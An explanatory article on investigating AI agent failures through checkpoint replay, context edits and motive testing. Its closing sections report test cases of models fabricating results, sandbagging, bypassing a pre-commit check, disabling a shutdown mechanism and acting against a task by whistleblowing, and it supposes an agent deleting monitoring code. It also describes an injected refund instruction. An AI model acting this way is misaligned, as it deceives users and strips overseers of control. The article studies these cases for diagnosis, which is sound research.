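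Canale and Soulis started with 792 attempts by small models and filtered out failures caused by bad luck. First, an agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at a task. The researchers then restored the failed run just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and replayed the agent's own action five times. They kept the failure only if the agent recovered at most once, which left 62 calibrated failures.

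Each of 13 diagnosing models read the full transcripts. The models were told that the run had failed but not what the checking program had found. Each had to name one step and one replacement action. The software discarded or shortened any free text in that action so that a model couldn't use it to pass advice to the agent.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Haiku's score rose to +47.4, which would have placed it fourth.

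Five of the failures were never repaired by any model in any continuation. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't undo. In the 13 runs where the checking program found three or more kinds of error, the average repair was 13 points, compared with 74 points where the agent had only left out an email and a refund.

The diagnoses also varied between runs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures a second time, its overall score changed by less than four points, but it chose the same step in only 74% of cases, and its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. For a single incident, it makes sense to collect several diagnoses and test each by replay.

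Seeing that the run has failed also seems to help. In a second test, models saw each run step by step, without its outcome, and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards and +30.6 when it intervened during the run. Three other models showed no clear difference, so the effect may be specific to Sol.

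The benchmark's main weakness is its narrow range of failures. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures, all in the same simulated business. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but it succeeded in 92% of 210 attempts. Only three of its failures recurred often enough to qualify, and even in those the agent recovered in 60 to 80% of the placebo continuations. If this holds for other capable agents, many of their failures will be due to chance. Replay can identify such failures, but there may be no single fault to repair, so the remedy is to make the agent more reliable or add a check.

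### An effective repair need not be the original cause

Causal repair tests whether a change at a particular step fixes the run, but that step may not be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could fix the run, and so could correcting the amount at step 40. Both repairs would score well, but the second would leave the agent just as likely to skip the policy next time.

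Late repairs can be especially effective without explaining much about the failure. In 117 diagnoses, the model replaced the final action of the run, and 90% of the continuations then succeeded. In most of these cases, the agent had finished without doing one last thing, such as sending an email, and adding that step didn't explain why the agent had omitted it.

An investigator can look for the origin by working backwards through earlier checkpoints. If having the agent read the policy at step 5 prevents the wrong refund, then skipping the policy was an earlier cause. The investigator can then test whether the same change helps in other runs. An instruction to read the policy first might prevent many wrong refunds, while correcting the amount helps only one customer.

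Another approach is to have the agent choose again instead of supplying a better action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that holds the earlier actions fixed, samples a new action at step k from the same model in the same context, and then lets the run continue. Repeating this shows how much the outcome depended on the action originally sampled at step k.

Redrawing step k also redraws every later step, so an apparent effect at step k may come from a later one. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the harmless lookup may appear to prevent the refund, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which redrawing has an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. This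 is the point of commitment, after which the outcome no longer depends on what the agent decides. It can come later than the decisive step.

Redrawing a choice can fail to reveal that it mattered if the agent makes the same choice nearly every time. In the concert example, the agent chose Saturday delivery because its notes and order sheet both gave the wrong date. It would probably choose Saturday again on almost every draw, so redrawing that choice would show little effect, even though replacing it with Thursday would save the order. The repetition is still useful for diagnosis because it makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. The investigator then has to change what the model saw, or change the model.

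Shah's software supports both. Besides resampling an action, it can force a chosen action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from step k onwards. Testing for a scaffold bug would require restoring the same checkpoint with a repaired scaffold.

### Sharing responsibility between steps

In one of Shah's test cases, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Both went wrong in the failed run. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing everything lowers the probability by at most 0.91.

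Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages the effect of keeping a step's original action over every possible order in which one could fix the steps. Here, fixing one of the two steps first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and fixing it second raises the chance from 0.30 to 1. Its share is therefore

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

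The other step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step a share near zero.

These shares are a convention for dividing credit and don't predict what a repair would do. Correcting either step would prevent this failure, even though each gets only half the credit. The evidence for the software is limited so far, because Shah checked its answers only on two small artificial models whose causes were known in advance.

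### Testing a diagnosis by editing the plan

DoVer starts from a proposed explanation of the failure. Many agent teams have a coordinator that makes a plan, instructs the other agents, and makes a new plan when the first attempt gets stuck. Ma and colleagues split a failed run at each new plan and ask a language model what went wrong in each part. Based on its answer, they change the coordinator's plan or one of its instructions, then restart the run from that point three times. Splitting the run this way suits long runs better than searching for one decisive step, because each new plan can fail for its own reason.

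With these edits, 18 to 28% of restarts succeeded on information-finding tasks and 49% on school mathematics problems. DoVer treats an explanation as validated if at least two of three restarts succeed. It has no placebo edit for comparison, so an agent with a 30% chance of recovering by itself in each restart would pass this test about 22% of the time. Ma and colleagues did ask the agents to criticise and revise their final answers on one set of 26 failures, but this fixed none of them. That makes easy recovery less likely, but it doesn't show how often the agents would have recovered from the same checkpoint without an edit.

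Between 29% and 67% of the tests on the information tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was for a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the needed link was. The agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases. An investigator should therefore check whether the agent followed a correction before concluding that the diagnosis was wrong.

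### Checking that the restored run matches the original

All these comparisons assume the investigator has restored the state that mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored them, and compared what happened next with the original runs. A fixed script chose the actions, so a model's randomness couldn't affect the result.

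The saved and restored states had identical hashes (short fingerprints of the data), so they were, for practical purposes, the same. When the researchers made five restored copies of a state, the copies also agreed with one another every time. Yet the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

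The snapshots had left out the random-number generator's position in its sequence, which is fixed by a starting number called the seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, while the restored copies started again from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run. Rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded actions with the same seed also worked, because this advanced the generator to the same position.

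Comparing restored copies only with each other, or comparing only the final results, would have missed the problem. The script retried each failed call until it worked, so every run received the same final grade. A language model might react to an unexpected tool failure by changing its plan, but the experiment didn't test this.

Restoring a checkpoint can also fail without an error message. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying back the saved database files had no effect because the program kept using the databases already in memory. Only a comparison of fingerprints revealed the fault. An investigator who missed it would have run the agent on the in-memory data instead of the checkpoint's.

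They therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. The researcher should set the required rate in advance and continue the reference run separately, without edits. They found no such figure in the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay.

Before each intervention, ReplayRCA's software repeats every recorded action and requires every observation to match the original byte for byte. This verifies the run only up to the checkpoint. Hidden differences are unlikely after that because the environment is deterministic and keeps its whole state in a simple data structure. In more complicated software, a perfect match up to the checkpoint doesn't guarantee that the continuation will match.

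### Exact and distributional replay

The kind of replay an investigator must certify depends on the claim. In exact replay, a restored run with the same random numbers reproduces the reference run step for step. In distributional replay, individual continuations differ, but each outcome occurs as often as it would in continuations of the live run. Claims about a specific sequence of events require exact replay, while distributional replay is enough for claims about failure rates. Distributional replay takes many continuations, and the original run provides only one outcome to compare them with, so the investigator has to generate more reference runs, for instance by repeating the recorded actions from the start.

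Exact replay may be impossible when the agent's model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and the answers differed in all four pairs of calls that could be compared. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

Such differences can be expected even at temperature 0 because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Shah notes that this order can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. A tiny difference in the total can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the runs diverge from there.

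Hosted models can still support distributional replay, as long as the provider hasn't changed the model in the meantime. The investigator should alternate placebo runs with changed runs. If all the placebo runs take place on Monday and all the changed runs on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night could be mistaken for an effect of the investigator's change.

Exact replay also becomes less useful once the intervention takes effect. The model's context is then different, so even the same random numbers can produce different words for reasons unrelated to the cause under test. One matching pair of runs may show that replay works, but estimating the size of the effect still requires repeated continuations.

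### Live services

Websites and other outside services can also make a replay differ from the original run. SymTrace, the replay system that Luan and colleagues built, records every response from the model and the tools. It replays those responses up to the chosen step, then lets the agents continue with live ones. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. The new run could therefore fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure.

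Even so, replay with recorded responses reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when Luan and colleagues restarted the task from the beginning. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the software could reuse only two or three recorded steps, and about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. This is encouraging for longer runs, although the runs tested were short compared with a deployment of several weeks. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and five of the 72 judgements checked by hand were clearly wrong.

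To continue a run from a checkpoint, an investigator usually has to choose between live and simulated services. With live services, the continuation could repeat a real payment. Simulated services are safer, but a flaw in the simulator can change how the agent behaves. If the placebo runs use the same simulator, any effect it has equally on both groups cancels out in the comparison. But if the simulator makes the failure impossible, both groups will succeed and the real cause will seem to have no effect.

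### Faster checkpoints

Repeating recorded actions is a slow way to restore a long run. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured an average of 14.2 seconds per restoration on coding tasks when they copied the files, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier commands. Their system took 1.86 milliseconds. It took about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, and did so while the agent waited for the model's next response to avoid delaying the agent.

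DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues examined, a typical step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its file data. The system saves and restores memory and files together, because if it restored only the files, a running program could still have in memory the contents of a file that no longer existed. Restoring memory should also restore the position of any random-number generator stored there, but an investigator would still need to compare the restored run with a reference run to be sure.

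At this speed, an operator could save a checkpoint after every action, including the one just before an unexpected failure. That would remove much of the practical difficulty of replay, but the operator has to start saving before anything goes wrong. Dong and colleagues designed the system for training and for agents that explore many solutions, so it can delete checkpoints that a search can no longer reach, but an investigator would want to keep them.

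Restoring a program's memory also restores the code it had already loaded. If the scaffold runs inside the restored program, correcting its files on disk may have no effect on the replay, and the investigator could wrongly rule out a scaffold bug. The corrected code has to be running before the comparison begins.

DeltaBox can restore only what is inside its sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works. If a false note led the agent to damage a database on another company's server before the checkpoint, every continuation will start with that damage, and correcting the note may not save the run. To test the note fairly, the investigator has to restart from a point before the agent acted on it, with a copy of the database as it was then.

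## Testing whether the context caused the failure

After restoring a run to a checkpoint, an investigator can use context ablation, which changes only what the model reads before its next action and keeps the model and the world the same. As with any other suspected cause, the investigator measures the effect by subtracting the failure rate with the edited context from the failure rate with the original. The usual precautions for replay apply, including a placebo. The difficult part is choosing an edit that tests only one explanation.

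### Four kinds of edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Suppose a client gives an agent a hotel budget of £600, but the agent records the budget as £900 in its notes and later books a room for £850.

| Edit | Example | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | The notes say £600, as the client wrote | The false content caused the failure |
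| Same content, different source | The £900 figure stays, word for word, but appears in a search result instead of the agent's notes | The model believed the figure because of where it came from |
| Neutral history of equal length | The request and the correct budget stay, and harmless text of the same length replaces everything else | The sheer length of the context caused the failure |
| Planted error or summary | The £900 note, or a compaction summary, goes into a run that was free of mistakes | The error, or the compaction, is enough to cause the failure |

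If correcting the false note prevents the overspending, the note was necessary for the failure in this run. Adding the note to a sound run tests something different. If the agent then overspends, the note can cause overspending without whatever else went wrong the first time.

An edit can easily change more than the investigator intended. A line such as "the budget is £600, NOT £900" corrects the note but also draws attention to the budget, so the agent might do better even if the false figure didn't cause the failure. The repaired note should read as though the mistake had never happened. The investigator also has to correct every later passage that repeats the figure, including the agent's own reasoning, or the context will contain two conflicting budgets.

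### Did compaction do it?

An OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails in the best-known report of compaction dropping an instruction, but nobody has published a test of that explanation. In the account that Willison quotes, Yue says that the agent had obeyed her on a small test inbox, and that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. This difference suggests that compaction caused the failure, but the real inbox also gave the agent a longer context and far more old mail to clear.

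The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule. Yue's diagnosis was that the rule was no longer in the agent's context, in which case the agent could not have ignored it. To decide between them, an investigator would restore the agent to its state just after the compaction, put her instruction back into the summary and see whether the deletions stopped. If they continued, the missing rule was not the explanation. Further runs in the test inbox could keep the instruction and fill the agent's context with harmless text, to see whether length alone weakens the rule.

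*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison at 590 compactions, using agents in AppWorld, the simulated set of phone apps. At each compaction, the researchers rebuilt the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions. In one group, the agent still had the recent messages in full. In the other, it had the new summary and only the latest exchange. Across 4,640 continuations, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step. Repeated actions rose by only about three per 100 at the first step, but by more from the second step on. The agent seems to lose track of where it was in the task, try something that doesn't work, and then look things up again.

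After a run's first compaction, even the group that kept the recent messages in full had only a summary of the earlier ones. The figures for later compactions therefore show the effect of one more compaction rather than of compaction as a whole. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that the researchers rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded actions and did not measure whether the result matched the original.

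Lost facts are not a full explanation, because an AppWorld agent can look up almost anything again. Min and colleagues therefore tested how strongly recent events still influenced the model after compaction. They sampled 24 possible next actions under each version of the history and measured how far the choices differed from those made with the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when an older summary preceded the recent messages, 0.233 when a new summary absorbed those messages, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. Roughly speaking, the new summary preserved 40% of the influence that the recent messages had in full:

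(0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.056 / 0.140 = 0.40.

Summaries also made it harder for agents to recognise that they had finished. At the last decision of a run, with the tightest context limit, the agent ended the task in 45% of samples when it had a summary, 67% when it had the full history, and 77% when the software had cut off the oldest messages. The experiments don't show whether the summaries left out the relevant progress, misdescribed it, or stated it in a way that the model failed to use.

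The wording of the summary request greatly affects how many tasks an agent solves. With OpenClaw's standard request and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 46.1% of 168 test tasks. With a request that Min and colleagues had optimised using another model, it solved 84.5%, slightly more than the 82.7% it solved without compaction. The model, tools and limit were the same, so the standard request accounts for essentially all of Kimi's drop in performance under compaction. The fault is in the scaffold's design, which produces corrupted contexts, though someone who saw only the failed runs might have concluded that Kimi was forgetful.

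While the researchers were developing the new request, some summaries contained a wrong variable name, which caused an error when the agent used it. A language model that compared good and bad summaries often wrongly concluded that variables from earlier sessions don't survive, contrary to the agent's instructions. Rerunning the step with the correct name would have refuted that theory.

### Finding the harmful compaction

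A long run may contain many compactions, and five actions are too few to show whether one of them ruined the task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, let the agent continue to the end, nine times from the context before each compaction and nine times from the context after it. They switched off later compactions so that these could not affect the result. The harm from one compaction is

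H = success rate from the context before it − success rate from the context after it.

The expected sum of the harm H over all the compactions in a run equals the success rate without compaction minus the success rate with it. The intermediate terms cancel because the agent's chance of success just after one compaction is, on average, its chance just before the next.

In 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 compactions made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and four raised it. Across failed and successful runs, only 11 of 197 compactions lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. An investigator who blames compaction in general, or the last compaction before the failure, will therefore often be wrong. However, a summary that made no difference may still have been bad. If the agent had already made an irreversible mistake, it would fail in all nine continuations either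 way, so even a terrible summary would not change the success rate.

Successful runs also contained 27 compactions that lowered the chance of success. Most compactions (151 of 197) lengthened the rest of the run, though only 12 added more than five steps on average. Several small delays could make an agent with a strict step limit run out of steps, even if none of them looks serious in the transcript.

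### Length or content

A longer context usually contains more mistakes, so an investigator has to separate the effect of length from the effect of the mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a very simple task. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it already had, so an old error did not automatically count again.

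If A₁ is accuracy at the first turn and A₁₀₀ accuracy at turn 100, the decline splits into two parts:

effect of length = A₁ − A₁₀₀ with a correct history

effect of past errors = A₁₀₀ with a correct history − A₁₀₀ with errors in the history.

Longer histories and wrong answers in the history both reduced accuracy. Length hardly affected very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models learn in training to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes.

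Self-conditioning can mislead an investigator, because an agent that makes more and more errors late in a run looks generally careless, when repairing its early errors may be enough to restore its accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents reason in this way, so they may be less vulnerable. But the software also removed the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning from the history, which might explain part of their resistance, and some scaffolds keep earlier reasoning.

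*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes a case in which old records made agents less cooperative. Two copies of a model played up to 500 rounds of a Trust Game, in which both do well if they cooperate but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. When Llama-3.3-70B could see the last 80 rounds, it cooperated 6.9% of the time. The researchers then replaced the records of the oldest 78 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation and left the two most recent rounds unchanged. Cooperation rose to 97.4%.

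The history covered 80 rounds in both conditions, so length alone can't explain the low rate. But the invented records weren't neutral, because they showed perfect cooperation. When Llama could see only two rounds, it cooperated 50.8% of the time, so the invented records did more than remove the real ones. They probably also gave the model a cooperative pattern to continue, and each cooperative choice then entered the real part of the history and reinforced the effect. A fairer test of the harm done by the real records would replace them with something irrelevant, such as results from a different game.

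The same edit raised cooperation in Mistral-7B only from 34.8% to 45.4%. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from another game. With 80 real rounds in its context, the fine-tuned model cooperated 100% of the time. Changing the weights therefore raised Mistral's cooperation much more than changing the records did, whereas for Llama, changing the records was almost enough by itself.

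### The same words from another source

Models may treat a false statement differently depending on where it seems to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they added an exact copy of the claim, labeled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one of these labels significantly raised the share of runs in which the model explicitly rejected the claim. The most effective label in each of those ten raised the share by 23 to 93 percentage points.

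The relabelled claim was a second copy, so repetition alone might have made the model more likely to reject it. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rejection rate by only about seven percentage points. To separate the effect of the label from that of setting the claim apart visually, they also put a copy between meaningless tags. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 16.7% of runs when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, 40% when a copy was between the tags, and 70% when the copy was in the system's memory. A little under half of the increase therefore came from making the claim stand out, and the rest from presenting it as a memory.

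The researchers chose problems on which the model had failed to correct itself, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary tasks. More importantly for diagnosis, the new labels made no significant difference to the final answers. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. An investigator who swaps sources should therefore count failures, because an agent may object to errors more often without failing less often.

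On arithmetic problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim was placed in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from an outside source. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true and not verify it raised the 3.3% rate to 70%. If an agent trusts an incorrect note, the investigator should therefore check the scaffold's instructions for a similar sentence before blaming the model.

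### A damaged world

Errors also affect things outside the context. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung et al., 2026) tested seven models on chains of related bugs, usually three, in real Python projects. The models solved 58.9% of the bugs when the human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs were already in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier repairs. In the second case, each bug still started with a fresh conversation, so the decline came from the state of the code and not from misleading history. Letting the models keep their conversations made almost no difference on average (36.9%).

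The later bugs were not inherently harder. GPT-5.5 solved 76% of third bugs when it started from the developers' code and 28% when it started from its own. Across the models with the standard scaffold, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were on bugs the same model had solved when it started from the developers' code. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, since a model can solve a bug once and miss it the next time.

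In one chain, the developers' fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. The agent later made a correct edit for another bug, but a test still failed because the earlier changes were missing. Someone reading only the later transcript would see a correct edit followed by an unexplained failure.

Suppose an investigator corrects the history of such a run to say that the agent changed all five files, but leaves the code as it was. The agent may believe the history, skip any check and fail again. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the early mistake did no harm. Or the agent may notice that the files don't match the history, inspect everything and succeed. The investigator would then credit the corrected text, even though the contradiction prompted the inspection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination of history and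 code off-support, meaning that the two could not have occurred together in a real run.

Editing only the history measures how the text affects the agent, with the environment left as it was at the checkpoint. To measure the mistake's full effect, the investigator has to restart from a point before it happened or repair both the history and the environment.

### ContextEvo

A run may last for hundreds of steps, and playing each candidate edit through to the end takes a lot of compute. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, present a shorter test as part of ContextEvo, a system that diagnoses context failures and then changes how the scaffold manages the context. It sorts the failures into four classes, which the hotel booking can illustrate:

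- **Missing:** compaction has removed the client's budget.
- **Degraded:** the budget survives only in a vague form, such as "keep it cheap".
- **Buried:** the correct figure is there, among hundreds of search results.
- **Polluted:** the notes contain the false figure of £900.

ContextEvo reads the transcript in sections and reconstructs the model's context at important decisions. It then compares failed and successful runs to form a hypothesis. If the evidence is still unclear, it holds the earlier steps fixed, edits the context at one decision, and samples the next action several times with and without the edit. It also identifies whether to change the part of the scaffold that prepares new information, the part that maintains the history, or the part that shares information between agents.

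The test takes little compute because the run does not continue after the sampled action. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only the effect on the next action and can't establish an effect on the outcome of the task. With the right budget in its context, the agent might search for cheaper hotels next and still book an expensive one ten steps later.

Some evidence suggests that the replay test is useful. On 46 long tasks in a command-line terminal, ContextEvo raised an agent's average score from 41.7% to 44.8% after one round of changes. Without the replay test, the score was 41.1%. Removing the test lowered the score only on tasks that the system had not learned from, from 43.1% to 35.3%, and raised it slightly on the others. This is consistent with replay weeding out explanations that fit only the runs already examined, though 46 tasks are too few to be sure. Reading the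 transcript in sections mattered more; without it, the score fell to 32.6%.

A context repair that helps with one kind of task can hurt performance on another. When Li and colleagues applied the changes learned on terminal tasks to a set of software-engineering tasks, both models they tried did worse. An investigator should therefore test a repair on the kind of task that failed.

### Reading the results together

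Suppose an agent takes bookings for a village hall and must not confirm a booking before the deposit arrives. The treasurer tells it that the school doesn't need to pay deposits. A compaction summary shortens this to "No deposits needed", and the next day the agent confirms a wedding without a deposit.

The investigator restores the run to just before the confirmation and generates 100 continuations with each edit. Two further sets of continuations start from a short run with a similar request. The second column of the table gives the invented results, as the percentage of continuations in which the agent confirms without a deposit. The last two columns show what the investigator might have seen if the cause had been the length of the context or a disposition to confirm too readily.

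| What the model sees | Result | If length were the cause | If a disposition were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context with an irrelevant change (placebo) | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Summary repaired to say that only the school is exempt | 8 | 60 | 61 |
| "No deposits needed" moved from the summary to an email from the couple | 21 | 61 | 60 |
| Neutral text of equal length, with the rule and request intact | 9 | 59 | 60 |
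| Short run without the false sentence | 6 | 7 | 61 |
| The same short run with the false sentence planted | 58 | 9 | 63 |

The repair removes 54 of the 62 points, so the false sentence was a cause. Planting it in a short, sound run raises the failure rate from 6% to 58%, so it can cause the failure largely without the rest of the history. The agent fails 9% of the time with a long neutral history and 6% with a short one, a difference that could easily be chance, so length is not the problem. The source matters too, since the agent is much less likely to act on the sentence when it comes from the couple, who would benefit from it.

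The diagnosis is that compaction corrupted the context. To find out why, the investigator can generate 50 new summaries of the same messages. If only two or three drop the words about the school, the original omission was down to chance. If 40 do, the summary request or the model's way of summarising needs attention, and trying a different request would help show which.

The results would have been misleading if the agent had already written "deposit waived" beside the wedding in the hall's calendar. Repairing the summary but leaving the calendar unchanged might lower the failure rate only from 62% to 45%, so the summary would seem to explain about a quarter of the failures. Restarting from before the calendar entry, with the repaired summary, might lower the rate to 8%. In those remaining failures, the agent would confirm the booking even though everything it had read was correct.

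## Testing whether the model is disposed to the behaviour

If an agent confirms bookings without a deposit even when everything it has read is correct, it may be disposed to do so. A few such failures could also come from bad luck or a lack of ability. To establish a disposition, an investigator has to predict other situations in which the same tendency would appear and check whether it does. It also matters whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes.

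### Mistakes and misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, separates two kinds of harmful action. An action is a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misaligned if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. The essay uses the term "model forensics" for investigating which of the two happened.

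A disposition can lead to mistakes, as when a model habitually skips checks, or to misalignment, as when it habitually breaks rules it has understood. Context corruption more often leads to mistakes, because the model acts on information it has no reason to doubt.

The right response depends on why the agent misbehaved. Suppose an agent deletes code that monitors its actions. If it was trying to speed up a slow program and didn't consider what the code was for, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it wanted to escape monitoring, it will look for a way past the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive protection.

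The deletion looks the same in both cases. Several motives can usually explain one action, and some of them would not occur to a person. Claude Opus 4.5 once made up search results after researchers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had taken the material for a prompt injection (hidden text meant to hijack an agent), which it had been trained to ignore, but its behaviour looked like deception. In another test, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly at mathematics after reading a document that said a high score would affect its deployment. It had often interpreted the document as an instruction to underperform.

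The essay lists ten cases like these, in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often suspicion is justified. Some of the explanations are only partly reassuring. For example, Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and took that action on purpose, which is harmless only if they never mistake a real situation for a test.

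### From reasoning text to experiment

The investigator first reads the chain of thought to learn how the model understood its situation, and lists the motives that could explain what it did. The next step is to find a change to the prompt or environment that should affect the behaviour differently depending on the motive. To test the motives, the investigator runs the agent many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without that change.

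Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training programme, used this method to find out why an agent running on Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle. The agent had to improve a company's funding pitch, and it found a legal review among the company's files showing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. It added its concerns to the email for investors in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance with something mundane.

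The model's explanations included many motives at once, among them ethics, the law and investors' interests. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate of the behaviour to 35%. This effect was roughly three times that of any other single change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together.

They also kept the content the same and changed the recipient. The agent disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If harm to the victims were the only factor, the agent should have told the regulator at least as often as the board, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too.

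Aditya and Gerson found that changing the prompt was by far their most effective way to test a hypothesis, although it can be hard to tell what any edit to the context has actually changed. They recommend combining several methods with different weaknesses, because the true motive is often unknown.

### A coding agent that avoided the work

The essay on warning shots describes a fuller investigation, which tested the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The agent had to set up an automatic check that would run on a code library before anyone could commit (save) a change, and then commit a small file. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the agent's commit. The agent could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

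The agent often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also rationalised, for example by claiming that its own approach was more proper than the user's. These passages suggested laziness, but the agent might also have misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone.

If the agent was avoiding work, it should have used the workaround less often when there was less to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. If the agent had misunderstood the task, the same model should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

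The second result makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. The first is consistent with laziness, but also with a model that takes shortcuts when it expects to fail, because fewer errors make a task easier to finish. Comparing the model's behaviour on a library with many easy errors and on one with a few hard errors would help to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers then looked for signs that the agent knew the developer would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would reveal the workaround, so an agent that expected disapproval should choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. They found no such difference.

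They concluded that the laziness was real, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment and could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

A cover-up would have been good evidence of misalignment, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, because a model can know that the user would object and still not try to hide what it did. Kimi's correct answers in the third person show that it could work out what the user wanted, but not that it had this in mind when it took the shortcut.

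### When a clearer instruction removes the behaviour

While solving mathematics problems, some models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. That looks like self-preservation. According to the same essay, Rajamanoharan and Nanda considered a more mundane explanation, that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear to the models which took priority.

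A model that wanted to survive should resist shutdown whichever instruction has priority, whereas a confused one should stop resisting once it is told which instruction comes first. When the researchers told the models to put the shutdown instruction first, the resistance disappeared. This rules out a drive strong enough to override a clear order, though a weaker one might give way and go undetected. The models also tended to settle the conflict in favour of finishing the task, which matters for an agent that works for weeks because its instructions will probably conflict at some point.

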